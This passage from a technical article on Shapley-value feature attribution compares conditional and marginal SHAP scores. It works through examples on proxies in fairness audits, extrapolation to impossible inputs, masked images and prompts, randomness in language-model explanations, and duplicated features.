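| Score for $y$ | +16.08 | −7.92 |

In this data, $x$ is always 1 when $y$ is 0, and $x=1$ is worth 100 points, so learning that $y$ is 0 raises the expected prediction considerably. Learning that $y$ is 1 leaves $x$ uncertain. Most of the score for $y$ therefore reflects information about $x$, which far outweighs the one point that $y$ itself contributes. Under the marginal value function, the score for $y$ would rise by exactly one point, from −0.67 when $y$ is 0 to +0.33 when $y$ is 1. A reader who compared the conditional scores of these two inputs might well conclude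 that the model penalizes high values of $y$.

When no two rows share a value for any feature, the deletion procedure gives all features equal scores regardless of the model. Any single feature then identifies the applicant's row, so the first feature in each order adds the whole difference between the prediction and the average, and the rest add nothing. In the bank's linear model, the applicant's rating was 6 points below average, and the scores for income, debt and years in the job were +30, −24 and −12. If the bank recorded each feature so precisely that every value was unique, all three scores would be −2.

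This is a realistic worry for continuous features such as income or blood pressure. Sundararajan and Najmi report that when they add a tiny amount of noise to a data set on diabetes patients, all ten features, including body mass index and sex, receive the same score. They also try keeping rows whose values are merely within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of the patient's. The scores depend on which threshold they use, and they see no clear way to choose one.

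### Which features are in the game

In Sundararajan and Najmi's example, additivity fails only because the games have different lists of features. If the list is fixed, additivity always holds, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. They also report large failures of additivity for an ensemble of two small decision trees. Each tree can use at most three of the ten diabetes features, so different lists are the likely cause of those failures too.

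The list of features also affects the scores for a single model. Adding $x$ to the game for $y^2$ halves the score for $y$, from 22.5 to 11.25, although the model and the data stay the same. Under the marginal value function, adding a feature that the model ignores does not change the other scores.

The same thing happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on records of 25,535 people from a US health survey to predict death within five years. The model uses age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. When they added body mass index to the list of features to score, it received credit under the conditional value function, and the other features became relatively less important.

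Sundararajan and Najmi used data on 442 diabetes patients to train a lasso regression, a method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The model kept body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement, and gave the other seven features a coefficient of zero. All seven still received nonzero conditional scores, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero. Someone checking such a model for fairness could see a nonzero score for a feature the model is not supposed to use and wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

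### The case for scoring ignored features

Defenders reply that these scores can reveal something that a list of the model's inputs doesn't show. Their standard example is redlining, the practice by which US lenders refused loans in neighborhoods with many Black residents. A model that uses addresses but not race can reproduce this pattern, because address acts as a proxy for race. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives examples of features that can reveal gender, either alone, like the name on a résumé, or in combination, like browsing history. Removing the protected attribute from the inputs, known as fairness through unawareness, doesn't work when other features carry the same information.

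Suppose a bank's model approves everyone from the north of a city and rejects everyone from the south. Half of the applicants are white and half are Black, and 80% of white applicants but only 20% of Black applicants live in the north. Approval is coded as 1 and rejection as 0. For a Black applicant from the south, the expected output is 0.5 before we know either feature, 0.2 if we know only race, and 0 once we know the address. Race therefore adds −0.3 if we learn it first and nothing if we learn it second, so its conditional score is the average, −0.15, even though the model ignores race. The address scores −0.35. The marginal scores are 0 for race and −0.5 for the address, which correctly describe how the model works but do not show that it rejects Black applicants more often.

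*Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) gives the best argument for preferring the conditional scores here. If one feature is a function of the others, a developer can replace it in the model's formula without changing the output for anyone in the population. In the example with two equal features, the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ always give the same output. If $x_1$ is a protected attribute, switching to $x_2$ moves its entire marginal score to the other feature, although nobody's output changes. The conditional scores stay at 1/4 each, because they depend only on what the model does with inputs that occur. Frye and colleagues write that these scores reflect a feature's "information content" and not the model's "algebraic dependence" on it.

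Researchers tested this with a neural network that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained it further with a penalty for any change in output when only the person's sex changes. The new model made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the data. Its average marginal score for sex was zero, but the conditional scores for sex were similar for both models. A company could use the marginal score to claim that it had removed sex from its decisions, but the conditional scores would cast doubt on that claim.

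Conditional scores can also help people who care more about the data than about any particular model. Frye and colleagues show that as a model's predictions approach the true probabilities of an outcome, its conditional scores come to measure how well each feature predicts that outcome. Using a survey of drug use with ten yes-or-no features, they trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and found that the gains in accuracy agreed with the scores for one fixed model.

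Chen and colleagues call conditional scores "true to the data" and marginal scores "true to the model". To compare them, they took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They trained a lasso model and ranked the genes by score. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one, because lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, including some that affect the response. But marginal scores were about as good when the researchers switched to the elastic net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal scores for loan applicants who want to know what they could change.

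### Reading a score as evidence of a proxy

We can't tell from a conditional score alone whether the model uses a feature, and we need to know that before we read the score as evidence of a proxy. In the example with equal features, the used feature and the ignored one both score 1/4. If a feature's marginal score is zero but its conditional score is not, its information must reach the output through other features.

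Even then, the score doesn't show that anything is wrong. Suppose the bank's model uses whether applicants repaid an earlier loan instead of where they live, and that 80% of the white applicants and 20% of the Black applicants had repaid. The conditional score for race is still −0.15. Many people would judge the two models differently, because a repayment record is a plausible reason to approve a loan. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) cites a definition from the US Federal Reserve under which a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the target solely through its association with the group. Checking this requires data on who went on to repay the new loan. The conditional value function depends only on the model's outputs and the distribution of the features, so it can't distinguish a proxy in this sense from a legitimate predictor that happens to differ between groups.

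An auditor also can't clear a model because one person's score is zero. In Rozenfeld's formula, someone who is exactly average on the ignored feature gets a zero for it however strong the correlation is, so the auditor would have to look at scores across the population.

Rozenfeld rejects the conditional value function altogether because he thinks it mistakes correlation for causation. He shows that with two features, the conditional scores are the average of the scores under two opposite causal stories. In the redlining example, if race influences where people live, race gets −0.3 and the address gets −0.2. If where people live influences their race, race gets 0 and the address gets −0.5. The averages are −0.15 for race and −0.35 for the address. The second story is absurd, so an analyst would keep only the first, as causal versions of the Shapley value allow. This is a serious objection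 to reading −0.15 as the effect of race on the decision. It is a weaker objection to the claim that race is merely informative about the decision, but under that reading the exact size of the score has no obvious meaning.

Auditors also have simpler ways to find out. Chen and colleagues concede that analysts can look for proxies by checking which inputs correlate with the protected attribute. That check can miss what *Now You See Me Now You Don't* calls a complex proxy, a set of features that reveals the attribute only in combination. But an auditor who has data on race can also compare the model's average output across groups, which works for any combination of features. In the redlining example, this comparison shows that the bank approves 20% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants. The conditional score for race derives from the same approval rates but is harder to interpret.

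### Estimating the conditional distributions

With $d$ features there are $2^d$ coalitions, and Kumar and colleagues point out that exact scores require knowing a separate distribution for each. Counting matching rows works for ten yes-or-no features, but not for many features or for continuous ones. *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a software package for conditional scores, divides the alternatives into two groups. Monte Carlo methods model the distribution of the absent features, draw values from it and average the model's outputs. Regression methods train a second model to predict the original model's output from the features in $S$ alone. This works because the conditional expectation is the prediction with the smallest expected squared error.

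Each method relies on its own assumptions. In the simulations in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023), the most accurate methods assumed a particular form for the data distribution that was correct or nearly correct. When the form is unknown, as it is for most real data, the study recommends either a flexible generative model or a regression of the same type as the model being explained.

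*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) extended that comparison to TabPFN, a neural network that was pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic data sets and can make predictions from a new table without retraining. In a simulation with normally distributed features, methods that assumed a normal or nearly normal distribution still performed best, but they did notably worse when the distribution changed. On five real data sets, TabPFN was the most accurate method for three and slightly behind tree-based methods for the other two.

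Ignoring dependence increased the error much more on some data sets than on others. On measurements of abalone (a shellfish), where the features had an average correlation of 0.89, the error was 8.68 for the method that assumed independence and 1.14 for TabPFN. On diabetes data with an average correlation of 0.35, the errors were 0.196 and 0.125. Computing time can also be a problem. For a census data set with 14 features and 16,384 coalitions, TabPFN took three days to explain predictions for 162 people. A slightly more accurate method took 35 days, though on different hardware.

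These errors measure the gap between the estimated $v(S)$ and the full prediction, not the distance from the true scores, which nobody knows for real data. Even a perfect estimate leaves a gap because some features are missing. For the drug survey, however, Frye and colleagues could find the lowest achievable error, 0.0436, by counting matching rows. Their regression method reached 0.0441 and their generative method 0.0536, while the marginal value function had an error of 0.0634. A good estimate was therefore possible, but it was hardly needed on this data set because matching rows could be counted directly.

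Faster computers won't entirely remove the difficulty of computing conditional scores. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that baseline and marginal scores on a data set take polynomial time to compute for linear regression, decision trees and tree ensembles that predict a number. Computing conditional scores exactly for the same models is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P equals NP. The gap disappears if the features are independent, but then the conditional and marginal scores are the same.

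*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) derives confidence intervals for a feature's conditional importance, which is its share of the variance of the model's output across a whole population rather than a score for a single prediction. In one simulation, the model $2x_1+x_3$ ignores $x_2$, but $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. Its conditional importance is therefore 1.28, although its marginal importance is zero. Knowing $x_2$ alone accounts for 2.56 of the 4 units of variance that come from $x_1$, and $x_2$ gets half of that because it comes before $x_1$ in half of the orders in which features can be added.

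With 500 rows of data, the method detected the conditional importance of $x_2$ in all 60 runs. But its 95% intervals contained the true value in only 77% of runs for $x_1$ and 70% for $x_2$. They did no better in another simulation with a correlation of 0.9, and more data didn't help. Gnasso suggests reporting one importance for a group of features that are this closely correlated. This is a problem for the proxy defense, because the scores of the strongest proxies are the hardest to estimate.

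Most SHAP users never see an ignored feature receive a score because, according to Jullum and colleagues, almost all of the software computes only marginal scores. They describe the conditional version of TreeSHAP as often "(severely) biased". Kumar and colleagues add that this version isn't set up to score ignored features, since a model's trees contain no information about features they don't use. Gnasso notes that recent releases use the marginal value function by default. If a lender leaves race out of its model and runs the standard software, race will score zero whether or not the model reproduces redlining.

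## What happens when the model is tested on inputs that never occur?

The analyst calculates marginal scores by running the model on inputs that combine values from different people. Some of these combinations match no real person, but the model's outputs for them still affect the scores.

### The causal case for the marginal value function

Suppose the bank's analyst wants the value of knowing only that an applicant earns 65. The analyst changes every person's income in the data to 65, leaves their debt and years in the job alone, runs the model on each row and averages the outputs. The conditional value function would use only the rows of people who actually earn 65.

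Janzing and colleagues defend the overwriting with a causal argument. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers that somebody enters into the model. In the world, income may influence debt, or something else may influence both. Inside the computer, the output depends only on the numbers entered, and changing the income field leaves the debt field as it was. To measure what the income field does to the output, we should therefore set it to 65 and let the other fields vary as they usually do. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes $do(X_S=x_S)$ for setting variables to certain values, as opposed to observing that they have those values. In this notation,

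$$E[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where $Y$ is the model's output. The right-hand side is the marginal value function. The absent features keep their dependence on one another and lose only their dependence on the present ones.

This argument assumes only that a program's inputs cause its output, so it requires no knowledge of how the features influence each other in the world. Lundberg and Lee had treated the marginal function as a convenient approximation to the conditional one, but Janzing and colleagues consider the marginal function the right definition. They warn against trying to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately.

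The marginal function also ensures that the dummy property holds for the model. If $f$ ignores feature $i$, its output is the same whether the value of $i$ comes from the applicant or from another person's row. So $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every coalition $S$, and $i$ scores zero.

Janzing and colleagues support their argument with an experiment on smartphone sensor data. They trained linear models on three features at a time and compared both kinds of score with a benchmark, each feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean. The marginal scores were closer to the benchmark. But a linear model's marginal scores equal this product however the features are correlated, so accepting the benchmark already means accepting the marginal function. The experiment does show how far conditional scores can be from the coefficients, but a defender of conditional scores would not dispute that.

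The causal argument also concerns the model, not the world. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, describe a model that predicts more drownings when someone enters higher ice cream sales, although ice cream doesn't cause drownings. They prove that features with a nonzero average effect on the output are direct causes of the real outcome only under strong conditions. Among other things, the data must include every relevant variable, the model must reproduce the true probabilities exactly, and no feature may be an effect of the outcome.

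### Combinations that don't exist

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with overwriting by using an engineered feature, one that a developer computes from other features. Suppose a data set contains $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3=x_1x_2$. To find the value of knowing $x_1$ and $x_2$, the analyst keeps both and takes $x_3$ from other rows. For the input (1, 2, 2), this might produce (1, 2, −0.5), which violates $x_3=x_1x_2$. The training data contains no such rows, so training gave the model no basis for a sensible output on them.

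If $x_3$ always equals $x_1x_2$ in the data, a model that returns $x_3$ and a model that returns $x_1x_2$ agree on every row that can occur. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with mean zero, the reference prediction is 0 and both models predict 2 for the row (1, 2, 2). The marginal scores for that row are (0, 0, 2) for the first model and (1, 1, 0) for the second, while the conditional scores are (1/3, 1/3, 4/3) for both.

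Impossible combinations also arise without engineered features. Rozenfeld gives the example of people too young to drive who hold a driver's license. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that if a model uses both gender and pregnancy, mixing the values produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

Other combinations are possible but absent from the data. In the moving company's data, for example, no woman lifts well, but the marginal score of 0.05 for being male arises only because the model would reject a woman who does. If the model instead hired everyone who lifts well, it would make the same decision about every actual applicant, but the marginal scores would change to 0 for being male and 0.5 for lifting well. The conditional scores would stay at 0.028 and 0.472.

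In this case an analyst might well want the missing combination to count, because a woman who lifts well could apply and the company's model would reject her. But a row in which $x_3$ differs from $x_1x_2$ will never occur, so the model's output there affects nobody. The marginal value function treats both kinds of combination the same way.

### Models that agree on all the data

Return to the population in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with probability one half. Consider all models of the form

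$$f_a(x_1,x_2)=a\,x_1+(1-a)\,x_2.$$

Whatever the number $a$, the model returns 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), and no other inputs occur. For the input (1, 1), the marginal value function gives

$$v(\varnothing)=\tfrac12,\qquad v(\{1\})=a+\tfrac{1-a}{2},\qquad v(\{2\})=\tfrac a2+(1-a),\qquad v(\{1,2\})=1.$$

The first feature adds $a/2$ whether it joins the empty coalition or the second feature, so its score is $a/2$. By efficiency, the two scores sum to 1/2, so the second feature's score is $(1-a)/2$.

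| $a$ | Model | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (1, 0) | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1/2 and 0 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| 1/2 | $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| 0 | $x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| 3 | $3x_1-2x_2$ | 1 | 3 | 3/2 and −1 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| 201 | $201x_1-200x_2$ | 1 | 201 | 100.5 and −100 | 1/4 and 1/4 |

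The marginal scores can be any two numbers that add up to 1/2. These scores reflect real differences between the models. For example, if a fault set the second input to 0, the model $x_1$ would still return 1, while the model $x_2$ would return 0. But no test on data from this population can detect these differences, because all the models make the same predictions on it. The model an analyst ends up with depends on the training algorithm.

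An engineer worried about a faulty sensor would want to know which input the model uses, but the conditional scores can't show this because they are 1/4 each for every model in the family.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two value functions a "catch-22". Chen and colleagues accurately describe marginal scores as "true to the model", but that includes how the model behaves on inputs for which there is no data to check it. Kumar and colleagues also warn that a developer can keep the scores from revealing a model's use of a protected feature.

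### How trained models extrapolate

Hooker and Mentch studied how trained models handle inputs that never occur by examining permutation importance. To compute it, the analyst shuffles one feature's column among the rows and measures how much the model's error grows. Permutation importance is not a Shapley value, but it mixes feature values from different rows in the same way.

Hooker and Mentch simulated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features each had a weight of 1, so a good measure should rank them equally. They trained random forests (averages of many decision trees), neural networks and linear models on 2,000 rows at a time. When the features were independent, all three types of model gave the same ranking. But when the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked them above the other three,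 and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Larger samples removed the effect if the correlation was low but only reduced it if the correlation was high. The linear models kept the right ranking throughout, because they extend the same straight-line relationship beyond the data.

A smaller simulation shows how a forest can make an irrelevant feature appear important. The outcome depended only on $x_1$, while $x_2$ was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. On a plot of the two features, the data lie along the diagonal, while the shuffled rows fill the whole square. A decision tree predicts the average outcome of the training rows in the same region as the input. The corner where $x_1$ is small and $x_2$ is large has hardly any training rows, so a region that includes it must also include part of the diagonal. If that is the part where both features are large, the tree predicts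 a high outcome even though $x_1$ is small. The forest's output in that corner therefore changes with $x_2$, which makes $x_2$ appear important.

The measure is right that the forest responds to $x_2$ in that corner. But this doesn't show how the forest treats real rows, since near the data its predictions mostly depended on $x_1$ alone. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks on such data, the networks' predictions differed from one another much more away from the data than near it.

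Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, found a more extreme case with SHAP itself. They trained three models to predict house values in Boston from 13 features, including a linear regression that also used products of pairs of features. The regression valued one house at $6,000, when its actual value was $8,800. The SHAP score for the property tax rate was +$448,000. To calculate the tax scores for this house, the software had used predictions as low as about −$1 million.

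The efficiency axiom does not prevent this. The average house was worth about 22.5. If that is the reference, the scores must add up to about −16.5, so the other features' scores must total about −465. When $a$ is large, the family $f_a$ also produces huge scores of opposite sign that cancel out.

High accuracy doesn't prevent misleading scores either. On test data, the regression explained about 92% of the variation in house values, more than the neural network (85%) or the random forest (80%), yet its scores were the least believable. Extrapolation had little effect on the forest because its predictions are averages of outcomes in the training data, so they can't leave the range of real house values. Hooker and Mentch's simulations show that forests can still produce a wrong ranking, however. The results for the neural network were mixed. Borgonovo and colleagues describe the overall impact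 as low, but the permutation importance of one feature was about 300% higher when they shuffled its values freely than when they kept the shuffled rows close to real ones.

Rozenfeld, who defends the marginal function, regards these as practical problems caused by sparse data or by models that extrapolate badly, and thinks analysts can often at least partly fix them. His reply is fair for the Boston house, since anyone who plotted the predictions behind the score would notice a value of −1,000. It is less convincing for features that are always equal. More data from the same population would never include the input (1, 0), so the analyst would have nothing to compare the model's output with.

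### Images with missing patches

With images, the players are usually pixels or patches, and the analyst has to replace the absent ones with something. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) summarizes the drawbacks of the usual replacements. Black or average-colored pixels add dots that were not in the original, while blurring removes fine detail but leaves coarse shapes visible.

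*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes an image classifier that correctly found a tumor in a brain scan. When the researchers blacked out patches unrelated to the tumor, the prediction changed to "healthy", even though the tumor was still visible. Blacking out patches also pushed predictions toward "healthy" across the data set, even when the researchers spared the central patches where tumors were most likely.

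A simplified example shows how such a bias would affect the scores. Suppose a scan has three patches, one with a tumor and two with background. The model returns 1 ("tumor") if it receives the tumor patch and at least one background patch, and 0 otherwise. In four of the six possible orders, the tumor patch arrives second or third and changes the output. In the other two, it arrives first and the next patch changes the output. The tumor patch therefore scores 2/3 and each background patch 1/6. The background contains no sign of a tumor, but it gets a third of the credit because it makes the input more like an ordinary scan.

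Sridhar and colleagues corrected much of the bias by training a small linear layer to adjust the model's outputs on masked inputs. On the brain scans, SHAP then better identified patches that were enough to preserve the original prediction, which suggests that the bias had distorted the scores. They found similar bias in a language model answering medical questions and in models for tabular data. For two of the three tables, the model's built-in handling of missing values made the bias worse.

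No common replacement seems to avoid the problem. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) looked for one that removes the information in part of an image without making the whole image unrealistic. They tried constant colors, noise, shuffled pixels and several other options, and found that the ones that removed more information also made the image less like the network's training images. Filling the gaps with a generative model did not solve this. For most replacements, the network still confidently predicted some class when the whole image was replaced. The study concerns tests of explanations, not Shapley values, but the finding applies to both. If an analyst used such a replacement for SHAP, $v(\varnothing)$ would itself be a confident prediction, and all the scores would measure departures from it.

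Some researchers accept unnatural inputs in exchange for a clear definition. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) replaces absent parts of a CT scan with the value for air. The paper acknowledges that this may create unrealistic scans, but argues that the scores are easy to interpret because the removal is explicit. This is a reasonable defense of the scores as comparisons with air, but a radiologist still can't tell from them whether a region scored highly because of its tissue or because the model reacts strangely to the air-filled gap.

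### Prompts with missing words

Analysts who apply the Shapley value to a large language model treat words, sentences or other parts of the prompt as the players. To remove a part, they can delete it, which may leave the prompt ungrammatical, or replace it with a placeholder. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* uses a special mask token, and Sridhar and colleagues used the made-up word "UNKWORDS". The model may respond to the strangeness of the altered prompt rather than to the loss of information.

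Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid placeholders by averaging over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could fill the gap, weighted by the probability the model assigns each one given the rest of the prompt. A token's score is the logarithm of the response's probability with the full prompt divided by its probability with the token averaged out. If these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.05, the score is $\log 4\approx1.39$. The weighting resembles the conditional value function, but the score is not a Shapley value because the method removes only one token at a time. If a prompt states the same fact twice, both statements may score close to zero, like the two binary features in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's example. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which commercial services may not provide.

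Deleting parts of a prompt can still give sensible results. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) reports a test in which researchers added irrelevant text to prompts for writing code. Their Shapley-based method, FeatureSHAP, gave this text a median score of 0 for every model tested, while random scoring gave it between 0.13 and 0.18. It therefore received no credit in at least half of the cases, though dividing credit correctly among the relevant parts is harder.

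### When the value function is random

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers and $v(S)$ can change each time it is measured. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) examined how this randomness affects the axioms. They gave gpt-4.1-mini lists of symptoms, asked it for the most likely disease, and treated each symptom as a player. A coalition's value was the similarity between the model's answer to the coalition's symptoms alone and its answer to the full list.

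Efficiency normally holds because the values of intermediate coalitions cancel out when we add up the scores. With a fresh answer each time, they may not. Suppose there are two symptoms, with $v(\varnothing)=0.2$, $v(\{2\})=0.5$ and $v(\{1,2\})=1$. The analyst measures $v(\{1\})$ twice and gets 0.6 when scoring the first symptom but 0.7 when scoring the second. The scores are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.6-0.2)+(1-0.5)\bigr]=0.45,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.5-0.2)+(1-0.7)\bigr]=0.30.$$

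They add up to 0.75, although the difference between the full prompt and the empty one is 0.8.

The analyst can restore efficiency by querying the model once for each coalition and reusing the answer. Naudot and colleagues prove that the scores then satisfy efficiency, symmetry and dummy, but caution that the results may make the model look less random than it is. Averaging several answers for each coalition makes the scores more stable but doesn't guarantee efficiency if the analyst draws new answers for every comparison.

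Even with stored answers, the axioms hold only for the measured values. Suppose one symptom has no influence on the model's answers. The prompts with and without it are still separate coalitions with separate random answers, so their measured values will usually differ. The symptom is then not a dummy player in the measured game, and it gets a nonzero score by chance.

The size of this error depends on the noise in the individual values. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) divides the credit for a summary among the documents behind it. One prompt produces the summary and another grades it, and both steps add randomness. If the coalitions' values vary independently, the variance of a Shapley value is a weighted sum of their variances. For ten players and equally noisy values, the standard deviation of a Shapley value is about 0.2 times that of a single coalition's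 value.

Suppose each value has a standard deviation of 10% of the total that the players divide. A score then has a standard deviation of about 2% of the total, while the average score is 10%. That is precise enough to separate an important document from a useless one, but documents with true scores of 9% and 11% could easily be ranked in the wrong order. The settings that control the randomness also matter. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that the measured quality of several existing attribution methods for language models varied markedly with settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are.

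## How do correlated and duplicated features distort the scores?

Data sets often record nearly the same fact twice. A lender might store both the size of a loan and the monthly repayment, or a debt in both dollars and euros. An exact copy adds no information, but except in special cases, including it changes the other features' scores instead of just splitting the original's score between the two copies.

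### What a copy does to one prediction

Kumar and colleagues start with two features, A and B, and add a third, C, that always equals B. Under the conditional value function, a set of features has the same value whether it includes B, C, or both, so $v(B)=v(C)=v(BC)$ and $v(AB)=v(AC)=v(ABC)$.

Write $\Delta(A\mid\varnothing)$ for what A adds when it comes first and $\Delta(A\mid B)$ for what it adds once B is known. With only two features, A comes first in half of the orders, so

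$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\,\Delta(A\mid\varnothing)+\tfrac12\,\Delta(A\mid B).$$

With the copy there are six orders. A comes first in two of them, and in the other four either B or C has already arrived. B comes first in two orders and directly after A in one. In the other three, C arrives before B, which leaves B with nothing to add. The scores become

$$\phi_A=\tfrac13\,\Delta(A\mid\varnothing)+\tfrac23\,\Delta(A\mid B),\qquad \phi_B=\phi_C=\tfrac13\,\Delta(B\mid\varnothing)+\tfrac16\,\Delta(B\mid A).$$

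The copy changes A's score by $\tfrac16\bigl[\Delta(A\mid B)-\Delta(A\mid\varnothing)\bigr]$. The bracket measures how much more A is worth once we know B. The copy raises A's score if A and B are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and lowers it if they can substitute for each other.

Suppose the model is $f=x_A\cdot x_B$, where each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is (1, 1). The expected output is 0 when we know neither feature or only one, and 1 when we know both. In each order, the feature that completes the pair gets all the credit, so A and B score 1/2 each. Once we add C, a copy of B, A completes the pair in four of the six orders and scores 2/3. B and C score 1/6 each, for a total of 1/3, which is less than B scored alone.

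The table compares this with three other models. The third row uses Štrumbelj and Kononenko's model, which returns 1 if at least one of two binary features is 1.

| Model, at input (1, 1) | A and B without the copy | A with the copy | B and C with the copy | B and C together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, independent features | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/6 each | 1/3 |
| Sum, independent features | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1/2 each | 1 |
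| Either feature is enough, independent features | 1/8 and 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/12 each | 1/6 |
| Sum, correlation of 0.5 between A and B | 1 and 1 | 0.83 | 0.58 each | 1.17 |

The second row is the only one where the copy just splits B's share, as we might expect. That model is additive and its features are independent, so A adds 1 wherever it comes in the order. In the last row the model is still additive, but A and B are correlated. Each carries information about the other, so A adds 1.5 if it comes first and only 0.5 if it comes after B. With the copy included, A comes first less often, which moves credit from A to B and C.

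More copies make the effect stronger. In the product model with nine versions of B, A scores 0.9 and each version scores 1/90.

Under the marginal value function, a copy does not change the scores if the model ignores it. But a model trained on all three features may use both B and C. For example, it might multiply $x_A$ by the average of $x_B$ and $x_C$, by the larger of the two, or by the smaller. All three models agree with $x_A\cdot x_B$ on every real row, but the marginal scores for A, B and C are (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) for the average, (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) for the larger and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for the smaller.

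### Choosing the players in a fairness audit

Suppose B is a sensitive feature, such as sex, and C is a feature that nobody regards as sensitive but that matches B perfectly. Kumar and colleagues point out that two audits of the same model can then give different results. In the product example, an auditor who scores only A and B finds that sex accounts for half of the output, while one who scores all three features finds that it accounts for a sixth. Both calculations are correct, and the model gives each applicant the same output in both audits.

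A company could exploit this to lower the score for sex by listing more features that carry the same information. With four such features, including sex itself, the score for sex drops to 1/20. The four scores add up to only 1/5, so even an auditor who knows about all the proxies can't recover the original 1/2 by summing. The auditor would have to treat the four features as a single player before computing the scores.

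Ordinary data preparation raises the same issue. Developers often split a category such as race into several yes-or-no columns (one-hot encoding). *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a biased lending decision in which "is White" scores highly because it is 1 and "is Black" scores highly because it is 0. The paper adds the columns' scores to get the total for race. That works in an additive model with marginal scores. But if there are only two categories, each column determines the other, so the two columns behave like B and C under the conditional value function. If race interacts with income, the sum depends on how many columns the developer created.

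Kumar and colleagues discuss a causal variant of the Shapley value, which would count only the orders in which a cause comes before its effect. If B causes its copy C, then C scores zero. They write that A and B keep the scores they had without the copy, but that depends on how the variant weights the orders. Three orders put B before C, and A comes first in only one of them. If all three count equally, A scores 2/3 and B scores 1/3 in the product example, so adding the copy still lowers B's score.

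### Features that are almost the same

Exact copies are easy to find and delete. Near-copies are more common, and we might hope that their scores become equal as the features do. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, prove that this need not happen. Their model is again a product, $f=x_i\,x_j$, and they let $x_j$ approach $x_i$ in the input they are explaining. They fill in absent features from a fixed background data set, as SHAP software usually does. With two players, the difference between the Shapley values is simply $v(\{i\})-v(\{j\})$, which here is

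$$\phi_i-\phi_j=x_i\,E[X_j]-x_j\,E[X_i].$$

When both features equal 2 in the input but have background means of 1 and 3, their scores differ by 4, even though the model treats the features alike.

The gap comes entirely from the difference between the background means. If the background data contained the same redundancy as the input, the means would be equal and the gap would disappear. The result therefore applies when two features began to agree only after the background data was collected, for example because a technician recalibrated one of two sensors. Updating the background data would fix that case.

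If a model uses only one of two correlated features, the other has a marginal score of zero. In Rozenfeld's linear example, however, their conditional scores converge, and each feature's share approaches half of the credit as the correlation approaches 1 and the two features' values approach each other.

In practice the split may be fairly even. Sengupta and colleagues duplicated one sensor axis in the kind of data used to recognize human activities, and SHAP gave the original a score of 0.33 and the duplicate 0.31. The gap is small, but it would still rank the original above the duplicate.

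Efficiency makes such rankings less stable. Suppose two features always share 10 points between them. If a small change in the input raises the first score by 1, the second has to fall by 1, so the gap changes by 2. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) works this out for a group of $m$ features with a fixed total, assuming that their scores all have the same variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\phi_j-\phi_k)=2\sigma^2\cdot\frac{m}{m-1}.$$

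If the scores varied independently, the variance would be $2\sigma^2$. Efficiency doubles it for a pair of features and raises it by half for a group of three, but barely changes it for a large group. The paper's main theorem is the more general result that no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that some nearly determine others.

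### Importance across a population

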